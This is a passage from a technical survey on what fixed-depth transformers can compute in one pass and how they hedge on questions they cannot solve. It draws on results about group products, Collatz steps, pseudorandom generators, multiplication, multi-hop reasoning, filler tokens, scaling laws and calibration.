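where the exponent −1 marks the rotation that undoes another. The new list is uniformly random, but in its product all the h's cancel except those at the ends, leaving h₀⁻¹(g₁ ⋯ gₙ)hₙ. Anyone who knows h₀ and hₙ can work back to the original product. If a shallow circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random lists, another shallow circuit could run it on many disguised copies of any list and infer the product from the pattern of its answers. That circuit would solve every list, contradicting the assumption.

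Long random lists of A5 elements therefore contain no sizeable set of easy instances that a shallow circuit could recognise and solve. In other tasks, the difficulty may be concentrated in a subset of the inputs, which complexity theorists call a hard-core set.

The last step of the proof relies on A5 being a simple group, meaning roughly that it has no smaller group in its structure that would reveal part of the answer. S5, the group of all 120 reorderings of five objects, is not simple. Every reordering is odd or even, depending on how many swaps it takes, and a product is odd exactly when the list contains an odd number of odd reorderings. A shallow circuit can therefore rule out half of the answers by counting the odd reorderings, which raises the ceiling on its accuracy from 1/120 to 1/60.

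He and colleagues compared the ceilings of four groups with the accuracy of four-layer networks on lists of 128 elements:

| Group | Chance of a correct guess | Ceiling | Accuracy of trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 (adding hours on a sixty-hour clock) | 1/60 | 1 | about 1 |
| A4 × Z5 (fifteen blocks of four) | 1/60 | 1 | about 1/4 |
| S5 | 1/120 | 1/60 | about 1/60 |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | about 1/60 |

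(The ceilings for S5 and A5 are for long lists and assume that TC0 and NC1 differ. The networks had the running product as a training target at every position.)

The networks reached the ceiling in every group except A4 × Z5.

### How quickly the boundary moves with depth

The ceilings apply to very long lists. On shorter ones, how far the A5 networks could track the running product depended on their depth. He and colleagues counted a network as tracking a stretch if it was at least 90% accurate at every position in that stretch. All the networks were 512 numbers wide and had eight attention heads per layer, each able to fetch information from a different place.

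| Layers | Elements tracked | Doubling at every layer | Twice the square of the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | about 30 | 16 | 32 |
| 8 | about 110 | 256 | 128 |

The shallower networks did better than simple doubling, which is possible because a layer with several attention heads can fetch more than one earlier product and multiply them together. The eight-layer networks fell short of doubling. The tracked length grew almost fourfold from two layers to four, and at the same rate of growth per layer, the eight-layer networks would have tracked about 420 elements. Across the three depths, the tracked length fits the square of the depth better than an exponential.

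However, the longest lists in the comparison had 128 elements, so the eight-layer networks could not have scored much above 110. With only three data points, one of them close to the maximum, these results cannot show whether the growth is exponential.

Merrill and Sabharwal covered a wider range. They trained networks with between 6 and 24 layers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 elements of A5, again with running products as targets. For each depth they took the best run and recorded the furthest position at which its accuracy was at least 95%. A straight line relating depth to the logarithm of this length fitted well, with r² = 0.93:

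layers = 4.8 log₂(elements) − 15.8

By this formula, every 4.8 extra layers double the length, from about 23 elements at six layers to about 310 at 24. That is good evidence for exponential growth, though more slowly than one doubling per layer. Width helped much less. Doubling it in six-layer networks added only about seven elements.

The two experiments give different lengths. At eight layers, the formula gives 31 elements, less than a third of the 110 that He and colleagues measured. Both sets of networks were 512 wide, so details of the architecture or training presumably explain the difference. Depth alone does not determine where a trained network's boundary lies.

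### Solving part of an answer

The results for A4 × Z5 show a network solving one part of a question and failing on another. Each element of this group pairs one of the twelve rotations of a tetrahedron with a number from 0 to 4, and these numbers add modulo 5. The rotations divide into three blocks of four, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and combining rotations adds their block numbers modulo 3. Pairing the three blocks with the five numbers divides the whole group into fifteen blocks of four elements. Because addition doesn't depend on order, a network can find the block containing the product of a list by counting how many elements of each kind the list contains. Which of the four elements in that block is the product also depends on the order of the list.

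The four-layer networks found the block and guessed the element within it. The block provides log 15, or 2.71, of the 4.09 nats needed to identify the product. A network can therefore solve for some features of the answer to a single instance and hedge on the rest.

We are inferring that the networks hedged evenly among the four remaining elements, since He and colleagues measured only accuracy. A network that put 97% of its probability on one of the four at random would also be right a quarter of the time. But its average loss would be about 3.46 nats, compared with 1.39 for an even spread, and the networks were trained to reduce this loss. An even spread is therefore much more likely, though only the networks' probabilities could confirm it.

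A shallow circuit can solve the second part. Each tetrahedron rotation combines a third-turn, or none, with a half-turn, or none. Third-turns change the axes of the half-turns after them in the list. The circuit can count the third-turns before each position, adjust each half-turn accordingly, and then count the adjusted half-turns of each kind. The networks could already do the first count, since they identified the right block at every position in the list.

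They also seem not to have learned the doubling trick, which would have given them the exact product of short stretches. The 25% accuracy appears to be an average over all positions from the sixteenth onward. If these networks had tracked the first 30 elements, as four-layer networks did in A5, the average for lists of 128 would have been about 35%. So the networks did worse on short stretches in A4 × Z5 than in A5, even though A4 × Z5 is easier in theory. This may be because counting removed most of the loss early in training and left too weak a signal to learn the rest, but nobody has tested this. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) suggests that similar shortcuts should exist for all solvable groups, which include A4 × Z5 but not A5. It leaves open when training will find them.

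Whether a network finds a partial solution can depend on chance. In S5, all eight training runs on lists of 128 elements learned to tell whether the product was odd or even, but only five of eight did on lists of 64. Runs that learned this scored close to 1/60, and most of the others scored close to 1/120. When the final answer was the only training target, no run on lists of 16 to 64 elements learned it.

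Some of the language models that Li, Guo and Andreas studied also worked in two stages, first finding whether the overall reordering was odd or even and then narrowing down the remaining possibilities. As the lists got longer, these models stopped getting the exact order right before they stopped getting odd or even right, so at lengths in between they could still rule out half of the answers. This happened at around the length of the training lists, so the cause may be unfamiliar lengths rather than too few layers.

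Partial information can also make an answer more likely without settling it. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) describes transformers trained to work out a yes-or-no answer at the root of a tree from the values at its leaves. They did no better than a network that was given only the number of "yes" leaves, and randomly rearranging the leaves did not change their accuracy. This count becomes less useful as trees get deeper, and accuracy fell from between 75% and 80% on shallow trees to about 68% at depth six. The experiment shows that these transformers relied on the count, but not that transformers are incapable of the exact method.

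### Language models without their chain of thought

He and colleagues also gave the A5 task to Qwen3 language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They described it as a series of rotations of an object and included the relevant parts of the multiplication table in the prompt. With a chain of thought, the largest model got 62% of the four-rotation questions and 29% of the eight-rotation questions right. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3% at any length. The models did equally badly on Z60 and A4 × Z5, where the ceiling is 100%.

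Models with dozens of layers should have more than enough depth for four rotations, so the depth limit cannot explain these failures. The models had apparently never learned to look up and combine entries from a table in a single pass. The result surprised He and colleagues, who had expected erasing the chain to make almost no difference in the two easier groups. On an unfamiliar task, a language model may be able to compute far less in one pass than its depth allows.

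Language models solve some ordinary mathematics problems without a chain of thought. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, experimenters let four models write out their reasoning, then replaced it with filler or other unrelated text and forced an answer. Accuracy fell to between 0.13 and 0.33. He and colleagues interpret this remaining accuracy as the share of problems the models can solve without serial computation. The largest model had the highest remaining accuracy, while the loss from filler stayed between 0.52 and 0.60 across the models. On the harder AIME competition problems, the largest model's accuracy fell by 0.82 on one year's set and 0.69 on another's.

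These figures are rough estimates of what the models can do in one pass. Nobody knows the ceiling of MATH-500, and models trained to rely on a chain may underperform when it is suddenly removed, but they may also have memorised some of the answers. The largest model comes from a different family than the other three, so its higher remainder might not be due to its size. After further reinforcement learning, the remainder stayed in a similar range, between 0.16 and 0.35 in 19 other Qwen3 checkpoints rewarded either for correct answers or at random.

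Other interventions suggest that the final pass does little more than read the answer from the chain. Given only the first half of its chain on AIME problems, the largest model got 33% right, and the correct answer already appeared in 38% of the shortened chains. Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it to about the level of an empty chain. These results agree with a theorem in the same paper that a shallow circuit can read the answer from the finished chain at least as accurately as the model does.

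The paper also proves that if a model beats the ceiling, no shallow computation can write its chain, even approximately. A useful chain must therefore contain steps that build on one another, and more of them as the input grows. In one experiment, four-layer networks that wrote only every second running product in A5 did no better than guessing. The theorem cannot explain that failure, because getting from one written product to the next only requires multiplying three elements, and four-layer networks can multiply about 30, so training must have failed to find the method.

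### Why filler adds width and not depth

A filler token, such as a dot or a blank, has no content that depends on the question. Because the filler is fixed in advance, the network processes it in the same forward pass as the question, and information still moves through the layers only once, from first to last. When a model generates a token instead, the token chosen from the last layer's output is fed back into the first layer, so the computation can continue. Filler adds positions for parallel computation but no sequential steps.

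Extra positions help with some problems. To check whether any three numbers in a list of n satisfy some condition, a network with n³ filler tokens can assign one to each triple and check them all at once. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that transformers learned to solve problems of this type perfectly with filler and could not solve them without it. A shallow network might compare many candidate answers in parallel the same way, as long as each takes few steps to check. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that filler lets a fixed-depth transformer solve more problems, but not those that need more serial steps.

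Merrill and Sabharwal's *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that fixed-depth transformers with a polynomial number of filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. To solve problems outside TC0, the network has to repeat some of its layers more times as the input grows. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes filler as additional workspace and repetition as additional sequential depth. The method for graph connectivity uses both, with n³ filler tokens to consider every possible intermediate node and about log₂ n repetitions, each doubling the length of the paths covered.

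Writing real tokens adds sequential steps, but Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 if the length of the chain grows only logarithmically with input length. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out any circuit of T gates if it writes T steps. For products in A5, He and colleagues conjecture that the chain must be at least roughly n/log n tokens long, whereas a number of layers proportional to log n would be enough without a chain.

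## Which questions do trained networks solve, and how does the boundary move?

On group products, the length of list a network could handle depended on both its depth and the solution it learned in training. The evidence also covers four other tasks: long steps of the Collatz sequence, pseudorandom numbers, multiplication, and questions that require linking two facts. The main weakness of the evidence on all four is that most of the papers report only accuracy. Telling a hedge from a confident error requires more information, such as the pattern of a network's mistakes or its loss.

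### Learning one class of inputs at a time

The Collatz sequence halves each even number and replaces each odd number n with (3n + 1)/2. Starting at 7, it runs 11, 17, 26, 13. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained transformers to predict a "long step", which starts at an odd number, goes up until it reaches an even number, and then halves until it reaches an odd one again. The long step from 7 ends at 13, after three moves up and one halving. With k moves up and k′ halvings,

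result = [(3/2)^k (n + 1) − 1] / 2^k′

Charton and Narayanan prove that the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits of n determine both k and k′, so a program could find them from those digits instead of making the moves one at a time and checking after each whether the number is even. The number of 1s at the end is k, so 7, which is 111 in binary, has k = 3. Each pair of values occurs for one odd number in 2^(k+k′), so large values are rare.

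Fifty-six networks, one for each number base from 2 to 57, each trained on about 300 million random examples. Every network had four layers for reading the input and one for writing the answer, digit by digit. Accuracy rose in steps, and networks using different bases stopped at the same few levels, such as 25%, 37%, 55% and 71%. At each step, a network learned a class of inputs that share a binary ending. It gave correct answers for nearly all inputs in the classes it had learned and for less than 1% of the others. The networks for base 15 and base 17, which both reached 81%, were both right or both wrong on 98% of the same 100,000 test numbers.

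Each stage amounts to taking one more binary digit into account. The table describes a network that distinguishes the last three.

| Binary ending | Possible values | Network's answer assumes | Share correct | Loss of an ideal hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | k = 1, k′ = 1 | k = 1, k′ = 1 | all | 0 |
| 101 | k = 1, k′ at least 2 | k = 1, k′ = 2 | 1/2 | 1.39 |
| 011 | k = 2, k′ at least 1 | k = 2, k′ = 1 | 1/2 | 1.39 |
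| 111 | k at least 3, k′ at least 1 | k = 3, k′ = 1 | 1/4 | 2.77 |

(The last column follows from how common each pair of values is, and is in nats.)

The four endings are equally common, so this network is right 56% of the time, the same accuracy at which eight of the odd-base networks stopped. In more than 90% of all failures, the arithmetic is correct but uses the wrong k or k′. For example, the base-27 network stopped halving too soon on a quarter of the test numbers and gave an even answer, although the right answer is always odd.

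Even a perfectly calibrated network would make these errors, although they look confident. For a number ending in 101, k′ is 2 with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8, and so on. The ideal hedge copies these probabilities, so its most probable answer is the one for k′ = 2. An overconfident network would give the same answer but have a higher loss. The hedge's loss is 1.39 nats, compared with 3.00 for a network that puts 0.99 on k′ = 2 and divides the rest in proportion. Hedging is the likelier explanation because the networks were trained on log-loss, but Charton and Narayanan recorded only the answers. Settling the matter would require the probabilities of the first digit, because the answers for k′ = 2 and k′ = 3 differ by a factor of two and usually begin with different digits. Once a network has written the first digit, it may be nearly certain of the rest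 even if it was hedging.

Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in base 24, probably because of how the number is written, since all 56 networks had the same depth. In base 24 or 32, the last few digits of a number determine its last binary digits, whereas in an odd base every digit affects them. Even the best networks missed the rarest classes. In base 24, the network was right on 43% of the numbers with k = 10 and on none with k = 11 or more. Each of those groups makes up about one input in a thousand, so learning them lowers the log-loss only slightly.

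### Telling missing evidence from missing computation

The first few outputs of a pseudorandom generator may not determine the next one, so before attributing a network's uncertainty to missing computation, one has to check how many outputs are enough. The Collatz task doesn't need this check.

A linear congruential generator produces each number from the one before:

next = (a × current + c) mod m

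where "mod m" means keeping the remainder after division by m. Plumstead (1983), in *Inferring a Sequence Generated by a Linear Congruence*, points out that anyone who knows m can predict the rest of such a sequence from three outputs. Suppose m is 16 and the outputs are 1, 8 and 11. The differences between them are 7 and 3, and each difference is a times the one before, so 7a must leave a remainder of 3. Only a = 5 does this. Then c is 8 − 5 = 3, and the next output is 5 × 11 + 3 = 58, which leaves a remainder of 10.

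Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on such sequences and tested them on values of a and c absent from training. They tested only generators that run through all m numbers before repeating. When m is a power of two, this requires c to be odd and a − 1 to be divisible by four, which makes the difference between successive outputs odd. The division in Plumstead's method then always has exactly one answer, so three outputs determine all later ones.

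Because the networks had trained on a single m, the first three outputs gave them enough information to predict the rest, but they needed to see many more. With m fixed at a power of two between 2^16 and 2^32, two-layer networks eventually predicted every output correctly, but the number of outputs they had to see first grew roughly as the fourth root of m. Their uncertainty after the third output came from the difficulty of the computation.

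For m = 2,048, even a one-layer network learned the task, and Tao and colleagues worked out how. The lowest binary digit of the outputs repeats every two steps, the next every four, and the wth every 2^w. After 32 outputs, the network can look back 32 places and copy the five lowest of the eleven binary digits. Its accuracy therefore jumps each time the number of outputs doubles. If it could only guess the other six digits, spreading probability evenly over the 64 possibilities would give a loss of 4.16 nats, compared with 7.62 for all 2,048. The network solves part of the answer before the rest, as with the blocks of four in group products.

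Plumstead's method needs fewer outputs than this one, and depth probably does not rule it out, because shallow circuits can multiply and divide. Training produced a method that relies on repetition, and a longer input helps because it contains more repetitions to copy.

Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, repeated the exercise with a harder family, permuted congruential generators. These hide half of the generator's internal digits and scramble the rest, and the software library NumPy uses one by default. Networks reached 90% accuracy after about ½√m outputs, which is 128 for m = 2^16 and 1,024 for m = 2^22. The exponent of m depends on the accuracy that counts as solved, and ranged from about a third to a half when thresholds were set relative to random guessing.

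Nobody has an equivalent of Plumstead's three-output rule for this case, but Tao and Barkeshli give a lower bound by counting. For m = 2^16, there are 16,384 possible values of a and 32,768 of c, so identifying them takes 14 and 15 bits. After the first output, 8 bits of the starting state are also unknown, which makes 37 in total. Each further output supplies at most 8 bits, so at least five more are needed, or six in all. Six may not be enough, but the networks needed over twenty times as many, so most of their uncertainty before then was probably computational.

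The same count gives a different result when the generator reveals very little. In another experiment, the networks saw only the top binary digit of each number. The unknowns total 45 bits and each output supplies at most one, so determining the generator takes at least 45 outputs. A network that is unsure of the 20th digit therefore mainly lacks evidence. By the 256th digit, its accuracy was 95%.

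### Easy and hard digits in the same product

Multiplication puts easy and hard questions into a single answer. Write two four-digit numbers with digits a₀ to a₃ and b₀ to b₃, counting from the right. Digit k of the product is

c_k = (s_k + r_(k−1)) mod 10

where s_k is the sum of all products a_i b_j with i + j = k, and r_(k−1) is the carry from the previous digit. The last digit of the product depends on one pair of digits. The fourth from the right depends on four pairs directly and on six more through the carry.

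Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, tracked the loss on each digit of the product while training a two-layer transformer. The network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit, which depends mostly on the leading digits of the two factors. It learned the third-lowest digit later and never learned the four digits between that one and the highest. It got the whole product right less than 1% of the time, and a twelve-layer network did no better.

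Two layers are enough to multiply four-digit numbers, however. Bai and colleagues trained another two-layer network with the intermediate steps written out, then deleted a few more steps in each round of training until only the question and the answer remained. This network got every product right with no written steps. Its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved the ones needed for each digit of the answer. Adding a training target for the running sum, s_k + r_(k−1), also led a two-layer network to learn the task, with no written steps even during training. Ordinary training had stopped well short of what the architecture could do, as it did in the group with blocks of four.

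The losses on the middle digits are a little more informative than accuracy would be. They stopped falling and stayed level for the rest of training. If the network had been guessing confidently, training could have lowered the loss just by making it less confident. The long plateau therefore suggests that the network was hedging in some way, though not necessarily by spreading probability evenly across the possible digits.

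Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, since a middle digit depends on digits spread across both factors. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, instead attributes the failure to the way the numbers are presented and the choice of architecture. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid and trained a network with only 321 parameters to update each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of up to six binary digits, the network correctly multiplied every test pair of 4,096-digit binary numbers. This took 4,106 successive updates, however, and a network of fixed depth cannot repeat a step thousands of times in one forward pass. The rule for each step can be simple, but Wei's network solves longer products by using more steps. Transformers given the same grid learned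 the single update perfectly, but failed on larger numbers when they had to apply it repeatedly.

Larger transformers sometimes succeed at multiplication. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model with two billion parameters, fine-tuned on multiplication, reached 95% accuracy. Wei cites a study that raised accuracy on five-digit products from zero to 99.9% through several changes, including making the network deeper, writing the answer in reverse and starting with shorter numbers.

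### Linking two facts in one pass

Some questions are hard because the answer requires an intermediate fact that nobody has written down. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a very simple case. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. The model has to complete a sentence giving the birth year of someone in the second group. It must find the matching person and then that person's year, without writing the name in between.

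Allen-Zhu trained transformers and several other kinds of language model, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens of web text. When the prompt stated the required year directly, every model found it at least 99.1% of the time. On the two-step question, every model except the largest transformers scored within five points of 33.3%, the score expected from guessing among the three stated years. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

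A score of 33% reflects a partial solution. The years came from a range of sixty, so a model that ignored the prompt would be right less than 2% of the time. These models had evidently learned to pick one of the three years in the prompt. If they spread their probability evenly over those three, their loss would be log 3, or 1.10 nats, compared with 4.09 nats if they spread it over all sixty.

A model could score 50% in two ways. It might link the facts correctly on a quarter of the questions and guess on the rest, since 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. Or it might rule out one of the three years every time and guess between the other two. With ideal hedging, the average loss would be 0.82 nats in the first case and 0.69 in the second. The boundary between solving and hedging would separate some questions from others only in the first case, since in the second the model would partly solve every question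 and hedge between the two years left.

Depth is unlikely to be the obstacle. These models had between 24 and 32 layers, and the four-layer networks of Sanford and colleagues learned to make four hops when trained only on that task. Allen-Zhu also reports that a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters, and with extra connections between neighbouring tokens, reached nearly perfect accuracy on a synthetic multi-hop task. Ordinary web text apparently does little to teach models this skill.

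Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning, but only if they have lots of training data*, trained small networks from scratch on questions that required chaining two, three or four facts, or "hops". As the number of hops increased, the data required grew exponentially and the number of layers required grew linearly. Introducing shorter chains first reduced the need for data but didn't eliminate it. In the task of Sanford and colleagues, depth had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of hops. The difference may come from where the facts are stored. A network can join many links in parallel when the input lists them all, but it may have to look up facts stored in its weights one after another.

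Allen-Zhu expects that larger models trained on more data may well do better at two hops. This fits the results in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), where Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Better pretraining can mean a larger network, more or better data, or longer training, so we can't tell from this finding which of them moves the boundary.

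### Depth, width, data and training time

The smaller experiments can separate these causes, because they vary one or two at a time.

Depth mattered most clearly when Tao and colleagues tested networks on values of m not seen in training. Networks with three or more layers could learn to predict these sequences, but accuracy dropped sharply with fewer layers. Changing the width from 512 to 1,280 made little difference. The task seems to involve several dependent stages, since the network first estimates m from the largest number so far, then chooses a suitable way to represent the numbers, then predicts the next one. Tao and colleagues point out that a threshold like this might reflect a limit either on what a shallow network can represent or on what training can find. On the scrambled generators, a six-layer network was already right 23% of the time at the 64th output, compared with 0.4%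 for a random guess. Tao and Barkeshli found that deeper networks had much lower losses than shallow ones with more attention heads and a similar number of parameters.

A wider network can do more in parallel. Going from one attention head to two greatly improved performance on unseen values of m, because different heads specialise in different prime factors. When the head that handled the factor 7 was disabled in one network, the network could no longer predict the digits that depend on 7, but it still predicted those that depend on 2 and 3 better than chance.

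The effect of data depends on its variety as well as its amount. As Tao and Barkeshli added sequences with new values of a and c, accuracy on the training sequences fell at the 64th output, while accuracy on unseen sequences rose at the 128th. The networks were replacing memorised answers with a general method. About a million of the more than 500 million combinations of a and c were enough for them to learn it.

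How often each kind of question appears in training also matters, but making rare questions more common can help or hurt. Charton and Narayanan retrained their Collatz networks on data in which large values of k were as common as small ones. The base-24 network's accuracy on ordinary test numbers rose from 99.7% to 100%, so the rarity of large values had probably held it back. Most other even-base networks got worse, and the odd-base networks fell to about zero. They may have needed many easy cases to start learning.

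Training time moves the boundary even when the network and the data stay the same, as the steps in the Collatz experiment show. Similarly, the networks Tao and colleagues trained first learned to copy sequences that repeat within the visible text, then much later suddenly learned the rule that generates the others. Researchers call such delayed learning grokking.

The order of training can matter more than its length. On scrambled generators with m = 2^20, a four-layer network that started from random weights predicted the 640th output with 4% accuracy after 75,000 training steps. Tao and Barkeshli started a network with the same number of layers from weights trained on m = 2^18 and mixed in a few of the easier sequences at first, and it reached 97% after the same number of steps. Simplifying the question can make it harder to learn. When Charton and Narayanan asked only for k and k′ instead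 of the resulting number, the odd-base networks never learned to do more than answer "1 and 1" every time, which is right for 25% of inputs. They suggest that this answer is half right so often that small changes to the network bring almost no improvement.

These results count against the strong reading of claim (a), that a network solves whatever its depth allows. On multiplication and the scrambled generators, networks of the same depth succeeded once their training changed. Allen-Zhu likewise argues that whether a network can learn a solution matters far more than whether one exists. Claim (c) has more support, because larger networks often did solve more. But the depth limit does not explain most of that improvement, at least in language models. Allen-Zhu's largest transformers had 32 layers, compared with 26 in the next size down, but they were also a third wider, so even the rise from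 chance to 50% on two-step questions cannot be attributed to depth alone.

### How sharp steps can produce a smooth loss curve

If networks learn whole classes of questions suddenly, one might expect the loss of a large language model to fall in jumps. In practice it falls smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power of their size. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that prediction depends on a large number of separate skills, each of which a network either has or lacks, and that the network learns the most frequently used ones first. Number the skills in that order and suppose that the share of predictions that need skill j is proportional to j^−(α+1), for some positive number α. Once the network has learned the first n skills,

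remaining loss ∝ Σ_(j>n) j^−(α+1) ≈ n^−α / α

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the sum covers all the skills not yet learned. Each skill lowers the loss in one jump, but when n is large every jump is tiny and the total follows a smooth curve. With α = 0.5, a network has to learn four times as many skills to halve the remaining loss.

The same assumptions predict how loss depends on network size and data. If every skill takes up a similar amount of the network, n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and loss falls as the number of parameters to the power −α. If every skill needs some minimum number of examples, the data needed to reach skill n grows as n^(α+1), and loss falls as the amount of data to the power −α/(α+1). With α = 0.5, halving the loss would take four times as many parameters or eight times as much data.

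Michaud and colleagues tested the model on a mixture of parity problems, some much more common than others. Networks learned each problem abruptly, while the average loss followed a power law. In language models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at a certain model size, but on others it declined gradually, perhaps because those tokens depend on several skills. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) later solved a simplified version of the parity task exactly, in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws in the multitask sparse parity problem*. With one fitted parameter, their formulas matched the points at which a small network acquired each skill.

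A complete list of skills exists for the Collatz networks but not for language models. As a network uses one, two, three and then four binary digits, its accuracy rises from 25% to 37.5%, 56% and 72%, and the loss of an ideal hedge falls from 2.77 nats to 2.08, 1.39 and 0.87. These steps are easy to see because the first few classes make up most of the inputs, whereas in ordinary text a single skill may affect one prediction in a million.

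A network's accuracy can rise steeply even when it learns gradually. Tao and colleagues found that the chance of getting an entire number right equals the product of the chances for its binary digits. With eleven digits, raising the accuracy on each from 90% to 99% raises the accuracy on the entire number from 31% to 90%. The Collatz steps are different, because accuracy on one class goes from almost zero to almost perfect while accuracy on the other classes hardly changes.

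Smooth loss curves are therefore compatible with the boundary between solved and hedged questions moving in jumps, but they aren't evidence that it does, because the average loss would also fall smoothly if networks improved their hedges without solving anything new. The quantization model also leaves out how much each skill reduces the loss. A skill that settles a question with sixty possible answers can reduce the loss more than one that settles a question with two, even if it is needed less often.

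## Are the hedged probabilities calibrated, and can a network tell what it cannot solve?

A network that cannot solve a question can still lower its loss by spreading its probability across several answers, but only if its features separate that question from those it can solve. Recognising a hard question therefore also takes computation, which has to fit into the same layers the network uses to solve easy ones.

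### When a network can recognise a hard question

Recognizing a hard question sometimes takes almost no computation. In group multiplication, the length of the list usually indicates how hard the question is. Other questions include the number of steps, such as "Which number comes ten steps after 7 in the Collatz sequence?" When the length is misleading, as in a long list made up almost entirely of the identity, counting the non-identity elements may be enough.

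In other tasks, recognizing the questions a network cannot solve is as hard as solving them. Suppose a network has to say whether the product of three elements of A5 is a half-turn. It also gets a second list of 300 elements, and the answers "yes" and "no" swap whenever the product of that list is a half-turn. Fifteen of the sixty elements are half-turns, so the swap happens on a quarter of the questions. A network that multiplies the short list and ignores the long one is right 75% of the time. To identify its wrong answers, it would need to determine whether the long product is a half-turn, which it cannot compute. It does best by giving its answer a probability of 0.75 every time, which makes it perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

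Complexity theorists study a strict version of this problem. Hirahara and Santhanam (2022), in *Errorless Versus Error-Prone Average-Case Complexity*, compare algorithms that answer "don't know" whenever they fail with algorithms that may give a wrong answer. It is easy to turn the first kind into the second by replacing "don't know" with any answer, as Bogdanov and Trevisan point out in their survey *Average-Case Complexity*. The reverse requires knowing when to say "don't know", which *Roughly Polynomial Time* (2016) describes as potentially "rather hard to achieve".

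Hirahara and Santhanam prove that if NC1 circuits can solve every polynomial-time problem on most inputs while making some errors, then they can also do so without errors, by answering "don't know" where they fail. This result applies to the whole class of problems at once, so it does not imply that a network that solves three quarters of one particular task could learn which inputs it solves.

### Why minimising log-loss tends to produce calibration

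The best forecast matches the frequencies of the answers, but developers may choose to train a family of predictors that contains no such forecast. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give an example using logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed S-shaped curve.

Their example has a single input, x, and an event that happens in half of the cases. When the event doesn't happen, x is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and when it does, x is spread evenly between −1 and 3. The event therefore never happens when x is below −1, happens half the time when x is between −1 and 1, and always happens when x is above 1. The S-shaped logistic curve with the lowest log-loss gives a probability of about 0.81 both just below and just above x = 1, where the correct probabilities are 0.5 and 1. A constant forecast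 of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss.

Logistic regression fails to be calibrated here because it cannot reshape its output probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for changing its stated probabilities would lower its expected loss. For example, if events given a probability of 0.8 happen 60% of the time, replacing every 0.8 with 0.6 lowers the loss, but no replacement would lower it if they happened 80% of the time.

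A more practical version allows only gradual corrections, whose size changes no faster than the stated probability does. If the best gradual correction would lower the squared loss by G, a measure called the smooth calibration error is at most √G. For example, if no such correction lowers the loss by more than 0.01, the error is at most 0.1.

A deep network can carry out gradual corrections in a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that training will usually have made any correction that lowers the loss. In a network that is short of depth, those layers would also leave fewer for solving the question, although a correction based only on the network's own forecast should not need many. The argument may also explain why some earlier image classifiers were badly calibrated. They fitted small training sets exactly, so a correction that would have helped on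 new images did not lower the loss during training.

A network can be calibrated without recognising hard questions, for example by always outputting 0.75 on the swapped questions. A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires calibration within many groups of questions as well as overall. It comes from fairness research, where the groups consist of people.

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that networks close to the lowest possible loss for their size usually meet this standard, for any sufficiently large group that a much smaller network can identify. Suppose a network with n nodes is badly calibrated on a group that a network with k nodes can identify. Attaching the small network and using it to shift the forecasts for that group would lower the squared loss. The combined network has about n + k nodes,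 so this shows only that a slightly larger network could do better. But the lowest achievable loss starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so adding k nodes can lower it by a lot at only a few sizes. At every other size, a network this badly calibrated cannot be close to the lowest possible loss. With k = 100 and a tolerance of 0.1, there are at most 10,200 exceptional sizes, or about 1% of the sizes up to a million nodes.

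The tolerance is an average over all questions, so the guarantee is weak for rare groups. If half the questions belong to the group, the average forecast within it can be off by at most 0.2. If only a tenth do, the theorem allows an error of any size. The theorem also applies only to yes-or-no questions and to networks that reach nearly the lowest loss, and it doesn't show whether ordinary training would find such networks.

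A small network can check whether a list has more than 100 elements. If long lists are common enough, a larger network with nearly the lowest loss must be calibrated on long lists separately. It cannot offset overconfidence on long lists with underconfidence on short lists. No small network can identify the swapped questions, so the theorem does not require separate calibration on them.

### Hard questions that a network cannot pick out

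Russell Impagliazzo's hard-core lemma, from 1995, applies to any yes-or-no function that every circuit up to a certain size gets wrong on at least a share δ of the inputs. Different circuits might fail on different inputs, but there is still a single set, making up a share of roughly δ or more of all inputs, on which every sufficiently smaller circuit does barely better than a coin flip.

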